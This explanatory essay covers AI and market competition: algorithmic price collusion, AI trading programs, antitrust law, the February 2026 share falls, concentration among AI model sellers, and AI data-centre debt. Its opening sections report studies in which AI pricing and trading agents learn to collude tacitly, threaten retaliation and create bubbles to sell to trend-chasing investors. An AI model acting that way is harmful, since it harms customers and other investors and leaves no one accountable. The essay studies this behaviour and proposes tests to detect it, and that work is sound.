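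Researchers disagree about how well AI collusion holds up outside the laboratory. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that language models raised prices 22% above the competitive level when the models were alike. The increase fell to 10% when one agent was more patient than the other and to 7% when they had unequal access to data. Adding competitors broke up the collusion, as did pairing a language model with a Q-learning program. Pairing a large model with a smaller one did not, because one led on price and the other followed. Fish and colleagues, however, still found high prices when firms faced unequal demand or used different kinds of pricing agent.

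Bichler and colleagues suggest one explanation for such differences. In their experiments, agents that were given the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high, even for identical goods. Agents that were given a summary of their own profits, and only occasionally revised a plan for choosing prices, drifted towards competition when they faced each other. The same underlying model can collude or compete depending on how a firm connects it to the market, so it is hard to predict which will happen in real shops.

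### Collusion between informed traders

Trading aggressively on private information is the financial equivalent of cutting a price. Suppose the public thinks a share is worth $100, while two speculators know it is worth $112. For simplicity, every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1, and they pay the final price for every share.

| What the speculators do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit each |
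|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 4,000 | $108.00 | $16,000 |
| Hold back together | 3,000 | $106.00 | $18,000 |
| One breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

Two traders each earn more if both limit their buying, but each is tempted to buy more while the other holds back. Holding back also keeps the price further from the share's true value, so other investors learn less from the price.

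Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators in a simulated market with Q-learning programs. The market also had a market maker, noise traders who bought and sold at random, and investors who responded to the price but not to news about the asset. The programs could not communicate, yet they colluded in one of two ways, depending on the amount of random trading.

When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, the programs learned to deter each other from trading aggressively by threatening retaliation. They couldn't see each other's orders, but they could compare the last price with what the asset had turned out to be worth. If the price had moved only moderately, they took it to mean that all of them had held back, and they held back again. If it had moved a lot, they traded aggressively for a while, which cut profits for all of them. Random trading weakens this threat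 because it can also cause large price movements, even when every program has held back.

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs colluded because they shared a learning bias similar to the hot stove effect. Aggressive trades sometimes lose heavily because of a burst of random orders, and the program then stops trying them. A program whose aggressive trades get lucky keeps making them, so further results correct its overestimate of their profits. The programs therefore become more cautious over time, which is profitable because all their rivals do the same. Dou and colleagues call the learned threat "artificial intelligence" and the bias "artificial stupidity".

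Both routes reduced liquidity and made prices less informative. In an earlier version of the study, Dou and colleagues reported that programs using the learned threat profited mainly from investors who ignored news, while those with the shared bias profited mainly from noise traders.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, which is absent by the study's own account. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, and Bichler and colleagues avoid it for a similar reason. But the choice of word does not change how much money the other traders lose.

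The objection that algorithms need too much training to learn collusion is weaker for trading than for retail pricing, because hedge funds already train some programs in simulated markets before using them. The results held across many settings of the algorithm, although programs that forgot old experience faster had a stronger bias. Collusion decreased as the number of speculators increased.

A better-equipped newcomer is a more serious problem. In the example above, a third trader who knew that the share was worth $112 could buy at $106 and take part of the profit that the other two had left behind. The earlier version of the study argued that firms would avoid adopting better algorithms because rivals would copy them and everyone's profits would disappear. This seems to overestimate how patient hedge funds are. A firm that expects to profit for a few months before its rivals catch up has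 a reason to upgrade, and a new firm has no collusive profits to lose.

Goldstein argued that simulations of AI traders are unusually credible because the programs, unlike people, don't know whether they are in a laboratory. This is a fair point about the programs, but the market they trade in is still simulated. Researchers lack data on which real traders use which algorithms, so nobody has yet shown that this form of collusion happens on an exchange.

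### Speculators that plan ahead

The programs above react to what has already happened. In October 2026, Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* covered newer work by the same three researchers on programs that also anticipate how their trades will change the market. These programs target investors who chase trends, buying because a price has risen and selling because it has fallen.

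In one scheme, speculators buy together after good news and push the price above what the news justifies. Trend-chasers see the rise and buy too. The speculators sell to them near the top, and the price falls back. Economists have known since around 1990 that rational speculators might profit by feeding a trend this way, but such a scheme is hard for rivals to keep going. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two obstacles. Once the bubble is large, each speculator would rather sell before the others. If one speculator spoils the plan early, so that no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing the culprit.

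In the simulations, the planning programs overcame both obstacles without communicating, by learning a more elaborate set of price triggers. When trend-chasing was strong, they settled on creating bubbles. This made prices more volatile, so it threatens stability as well as fairness.

It also differs from spoofing because the speculators intend every order to trade. A ban on placing orders with the intent to cancel would therefore not cover it.

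### Intent, agreement and shared software

The law on market manipulation often depends on intent. According to the University of Michigan, Wellman told the US Senate's banking committee in 2023 that it was unclear how the law would apply to a program that learns manipulation on its own. If the owner asked only for profit and the program has no intent in the legal sense, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Wellman urged lawmakers to find a way to define intent for AI systems.

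Competition law has a similar gap. US law against price-fixing requires some kind of agreement, and programs can learn to match each other's prices without one. So far, courts and legislatures have mostly dealt with the easier case of competitors buying the same pricing software.

The best-known example is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued in 2024, alleging that landlords shared confidential data through the software and used its recommendations to keep rents high. In November 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competing landlords' confidential data to generate recommendations, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. In a separate case, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 against guests of Las Vegas hotels that licensed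 the same pricing software as one another. It held that the licences did not in themselves restrain competition between the hotels.

California's pricing-algorithm law, AB 325, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It bans using such a method as part of a conspiracy, and bans coercing another firm into adopting the prices it recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The definition is broad enough that it might cover two shops whose agents run on the same language model and watch each other's prices. But without coercion, a plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy, and the experiments by Fish and colleagues involved none.

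Prosecutors may still not accept ignorance as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A firm could meet that standard by testing its program before using it. It could put the program in a simulated market, cut a rival's price and see whether the program retaliates, as Calvano and his co-authors did. This test would expose a learned threat to retaliate but miss the shared bias that Dou and colleagues found, because programs with that bias never retaliate. To detect the bias, the firm would have to compare the program's trades with those of a competitive trader who had the same information.

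## Industries exposed to AI and the market for AI models

A firm can also lose its business to AI in a market that works well, because a newcomer offers a cheaper alternative. Within about a week in February 2026, investors decided that this might soon happen to firms in three industries.

### The share-price falls of February 2026

Share prices fell first at software and data companies. On Friday 30 January, the AI company Anthropic released plug-ins for its Claude Cowork agent that automate legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis tasks. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Indyk and Masoni, also writing for Reuters, reported falls at RELX and Wolters Kluwer, two European providers of legal analytics.

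Shares in insurance brokers, who help customers choose and buy policies, fell next. Hughes (2026), in *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears*, linked the fall to an app launched by the online insurance agent Insurify that lets people compare policies inside ChatGPT. Wealth managers' shares fell a day later, after the start-up Altruist released a tool that drafts tax plans from a client's documents. ThinkAdvisor's *Wealth Manager Stocks Sink as Altruist Releases AI Tax Tool* (2026) covers the American firms, and Giannotti (2026), in *What is Altruist?*, covers the British ones.

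| Date | AI product | Falls in share price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Anthropic's plug-ins | Thomson Reuters nearly 18%, RELX up to 17%, Wolters Kluwer up to 13% |
| 9 February | Insurify's app in ChatGPT | Willis Towers Watson 12%, Gallagher 9.9%, Aon 9.3% |
| 10 February | Altruist's tax tool | Schwab, Raymond James and LPL over 7%, St James's Place 13% |

These were not general market falls. The S&P 500 rose 0.5% on the day the brokers fell, as Divine noted in *Stock Shock*.

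The products look too small to explain the losses. Insurify's app deals with retail car insurance, whereas Aon and Willis Towers Watson mostly arrange cover for companies, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Insurify's co-chief executive said the reaction was possibly an "overreaction". Digital Wealth News' *Advisor Tech Talk (Week of 2/17/26)* (2026) pointed out that other firms had sold tools like Altruist's for years, and such tools are sold to financial advisers, the people they were supposed to replace. The London Stock Exchange Group fell 13% in the software rout although it had no overlap with Anthropic's product, according to interactive investor's *AI software sell-off*.

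Even the trigger for the brokers' fall is uncertain. News of the Insurify app broke on 3 February, six days before the fall, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Disruption* (2026). Leader's Edge's *Insurance Brokers Plunge on AI Fears* (2026) attributes the fall to a home-insurance app from the Spanish insurer Tuio, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, approved on the day of the fall. Investors may have been reacting less to either app than to the prospect of people buying insurance through a chatbot.

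### Expected losses and lost customers

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, so it can fall a long way before the firm loses any customers. A standard formula values a share by dividing next year's payment by the difference between the return investors want and the expected growth rate of payments. If a share will pay $1 next year, payments are expected to grow 3% a year after that, and investors want a return of 8%, the price is $1 / (0.08 − 0.03) = $20. If expected growth drops to 2.3%, the price falls to $1 / (0.08 − 0.023), or about $17.54. A reduction of only 0.7 percentage points in expected growth therefore lowers the price by 12%, as large a fall as the one at Willis Towers Watson.

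The education company Chegg is a better example of disruption. Vipra and Korinek (2023) write in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that its shares fell 48% after it reported that ChatGPT was affecting its business. That bad news came from Chegg's own customers, unlike the bad news of February 2026, which came from other companies' product launches.

Most brokers' shares were still below their earlier highs in late March, according to Leader's Edge, but share prices reflect only what investors expect. A better test of AI's effect is whether brokers keep their clients and how much they earn from each one. Revenue alone could mislead because it also depends on insurance prices, which analysts at the investment bank William Blair described as relatively soft. A broker on a 10% commission earns $100,000 from a $1 million premium but only $92,000 if the premium drops by 8%,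 and an investor who saw only the lower revenue might blame AI. The William Blair analysts also studied AI as a way for the large brokers to become more efficient, so it could raise their profits. Robinson (2026) argued in *The February 9 Fallacy* that the market had misjudged what brokers do.

### How the 2015 criterion fares

The 2015 agenda's list included insurance, and insurers fit its criterion of complex, highly rewarded prediction. But brokers' shares fell the most, and the apps that alarmed their investors compare quotes, which takes little prediction. The criterion therefore pointed to the right industry but does not explain why brokers' shares fell.

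Wealth management fits about half of this description. Tax rules are complicated, and wealthy clients will pay well for expertise in them, but applying a tax code doesn't require predicting an agent's behaviour. The experts consulted for ThinkAdvisor's *Altruist's Big Reveal Sent Wealth Management Stocks Tumbling* (2026) expected AI to change how advisers work rather than displace them.

Business software was not on the list. Until 2026 investors generally assumed that software companies would gain from AI. But much of their income comes from licences priced per user, which makes them vulnerable in a way the criterion doesn't cover. For example, a firm might pay $50 a month for each of 100 employees to use a reporting program. If an AI agent starts fetching the figures for everyone, and only 20 employees still open the program themselves, the monthly bill could drop from $5,000 to $1,000,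 an 80% loss of revenue for the software company even though the firm is still a customer.

A firm's assets seem a better guide to its exposure to AI than the complexity of its work. According to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, the tool threatened Thomson Reuters' software for automating legal work more than its large legal database. A newcomer with a good model can imitate the software fairly cheaply, but it would still need the database. Vipra and Korinek similarly argued in 2023 that AI companies would find it hard to replace firms with their own specialised data.

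### Why there might be few sellers of AI

If newcomers take business from established firms, many of them will depend on another company's AI, as Insurify does by running its app inside ChatGPT. Whether customers keep the savings depends partly on competition between the companies that sell foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products run. FLI asked in its 2015 survey what drives winner-take-all industries, and Vipra and Korinek later answered in detail for the foundation model industry.

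Their argument starts from costs. Training a model costs a great deal once, while serving each extra user costs little:

average cost per user = training cost / number of users + running cost per user

Suppose training costs $1 billion and a year's service costs $20 per user.

| Users | Training cost per user | Running cost per user | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $100 | $20 | $120 |
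| 100 million | $10 | $20 | $30 |

The larger seller could charge $40 and make a profit, while the smaller one would lose $80 on every user at that price. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and check contracts, so one company can spread its training cost over many industries.

The leading companies also got early access to advanced chips, good training data and experienced researchers, which are all scarce. Conversations with users can improve a model, which attracts more users, although Vipra and Korinek thought this effect was minor compared with the savings from scale. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which a single seller can supply everyone most cheaply, but they expected strong competition among less advanced models.

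Korinek and Vipra (2024) revised their account a year later in *Concentrating Intelligence*, after the market had changed greatly. They counted 16 AI developers with models better than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of its rivals in 2023. In blind comparisons, users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

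The cost argument holds if rivals decline to pay for training, but several paid because they expected an enormous eventual payoff. Once two companies have each spent their $1 billion, that money is gone whatever they charge, so each gains by undercutting the other as long as the price stays above the running cost of $20. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought that AI prices in 2024 were close to it. At $20, neither company recovers its $1 billion. High fixed costs therefore lead either to few sellers or to sellers that lose money for as long as their investors allow.

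Each new generation of models also costs more to develop. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023 and that such spending on leading models had been growing about threefold a year. At that pace, the figure for 2026 would be nearly $4 billion. Fewer companies can afford each new generation, so the market could become concentrated later even though competition is fierce now.

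### Measuring concentration

Kohli measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of squared market shares. With shares in per cent, it ranges from near 0 for a market of many tiny sellers to 10,000 for a monopoly. A market whose four sellers hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% has an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

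The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration by adding the squares of sellers' market shares, depends on which companies count as separate sellers. At the end of 2023, OpenAI took 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%, according to *Concentrating Intelligence*. Those shares contribute 1,521 + 900 + 49 = 2,470 to the index. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. If the two companies count as one seller with 69%, the total nearly doubles to 4,761 + 49 = 4,810.

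A market with a high HHI can still be competitive. Two equal-sized petrol stations on the same corner have an HHI of 5,000, but they may cut prices until neither makes much money. Ten sellers of equal size have an HHI of only 1,000, but if their pricing programs have learned to collude, customers pay as if there were far fewer sellers. Assessing competition therefore requires looking at prices and at whether customers switch sellers.

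### Prices and switching

The best data on industries exposed to AI and the market for AI models come from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues' *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, and business customers of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

On OpenRouter, usage was concentrated within most uses. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration was close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for many other uses, including programming, health and marketing. It was much lower for the marketplace as a whole because different companies led in different uses.

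Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most used models in December had been on sale in February. The lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price customers paid hardly changed because they kept choosing newer and better models.

Much of the price pressure comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them trail the leading proprietary models by some months. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than proprietary models with similar test scores, and by late 2025 some were available from more than 20 competing hosts. Open-weight models can hold down prices even for people who never use them. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes an economic model in which the customers willing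 to pay least switch to the open model, the most demanding customers stay with the proprietary seller, and the seller cuts prices for those in between to keep them.

Yet open models accounted for 25% of OpenRouter usage in December 2025, down from 45% in August and about the same as in January. If most customers turn down a 90% discount, either the tests don't measure something customers care about or customers don't trust the cheaper product. Either would let proprietary sellers charge more than their costs. Customers can also be loyal to a seller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly all its usage replaced usage of the previous Sonnet, with little effect on other companies' models.

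The evidence that businesses use several models is weaker than it sounds. The share of Azure customers using more than one model rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to nearly half in mid-2025, but most of these firms still did over 90% of their work with a single model. OpenAI's models were also the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so a firm using two models often had only one supplier.

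OpenRouter's data probably overstate how readily users switch models, because its customers are mainly app developers, about half of its recent usage was programming, and the service exists to make switching easy. Ordinary users seem to switch much less. Kohli's figure for consumer chatbots corresponds to an HHI of about 6,600. Competition for developers appears to be working well, while the consumer market is closer to the concentration Vipra and Korinek feared.

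### Chips, cloud companies and the competition authorities

AI developers also depend on suppliers that face much less competition than they do. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for the graphics chips used in data centres. That share alone gives an HHI of more than 9,600.

Most developers rent those chips from cloud companies, which may also be their investors, distributors and competitors. By late 2024 Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google's parent company had invested in Anthropic. A cloud company in this position could give its partner scarce chips first or make it expensive for the partner to leave. It can also absorb a rival without buying it, as Microsoft did in March 2024 when it hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

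Competition authorities have mostly warned about these ties without undoing them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) named three risks in 2024: that firms might restrict access to key inputs, that companies might use their power in consumer or business markets to distort the market for models, and that partnerships might entrench the leaders. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that cloud partnerships could raise switching costs and give cloud companies access to sensitive information about AI developers. That March, the CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it. In December 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Meta's rules were shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. None of these steps is a finding that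 a company broke the law.

Some ties between cloud providers and AI developers have loosened without anyone ordering it. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Azure did not sell Anthropic's models. By the end of 2025 Anthropic was selling Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Demirer and colleagues noted. Selling through three clouds gives each of them less leverage over a developer, but a new developer without a popular model lacks that bargaining power.

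### Borrowing to build AI

All this computing needs data centres, and technology companies increasingly borrow to build them. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) summarises the Bank of England's report of 26 November 2026. The Bank estimated that AI-related bond issues by the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, would more than double in the year to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

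The Bank of England estimated the hyperscalers' total debts and commitments at just over $4 trillion. The figure includes leases, promises to buy equipment, guarantees and backup facilities as well as borrowing, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Some of those commitments will cost nothing unless something goes wrong.

Investing in AI creates a risk that would exist even if no bank or fund used AI to trade. Suppose a company set up to own one data centre borrows $8 billion at 6% and owes $480 million a year in interest. It rents the building out for $900 million a year. When the lease ends, computing has become cheaper and the next tenant will pay only $400 million. The rent no longer covers the interest, although every model in the building may have worked perfectly. If a hyperscaler guaranteed the debt, it takes the loss; otherwise,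 the lenders do.

Competition between AI sellers makes this more likely. Prices close to running costs are good for customers but leave little to repay the money spent on training and buildings. The analyst Azeem Azhar, in an interview that excessreturnspod published as *Full Transcript*, estimated that AI sales in June 2026 were running at $175 billion a year. This rough figure overstates what users spend on AI, because it includes what AI developers pay cloud companies for training, and some of that money comes from the developers' investors. Sales were also growing fast, and a data centre has years to earn back its cost, so borrowing more than a year's sales is not in itself a sign of trouble. The danger is that lenders have committed money assuming the growth will continue.

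Losses could spread well beyond technology companies. If investors lowered their forecasts of AI revenue, shares and bonds tied to AI would fall together. Funds that had bought them with borrowed money might then have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to repay their lenders. A mild version of this happened in November 2026, when companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week. The Bank found that hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing. The fall hardly affected other markets, and prices partly recovered.

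Trading halts and kill switches would do little about this, because pausing trading doesn't help a borrower who cannot pay. Supervisors would need to know in advance who would bear the losses, and the Bank warned that this is hard to see. Many of the deals run through separate companies like the one in the example, and the hyperscaler keeps its guarantees off its balance sheet.
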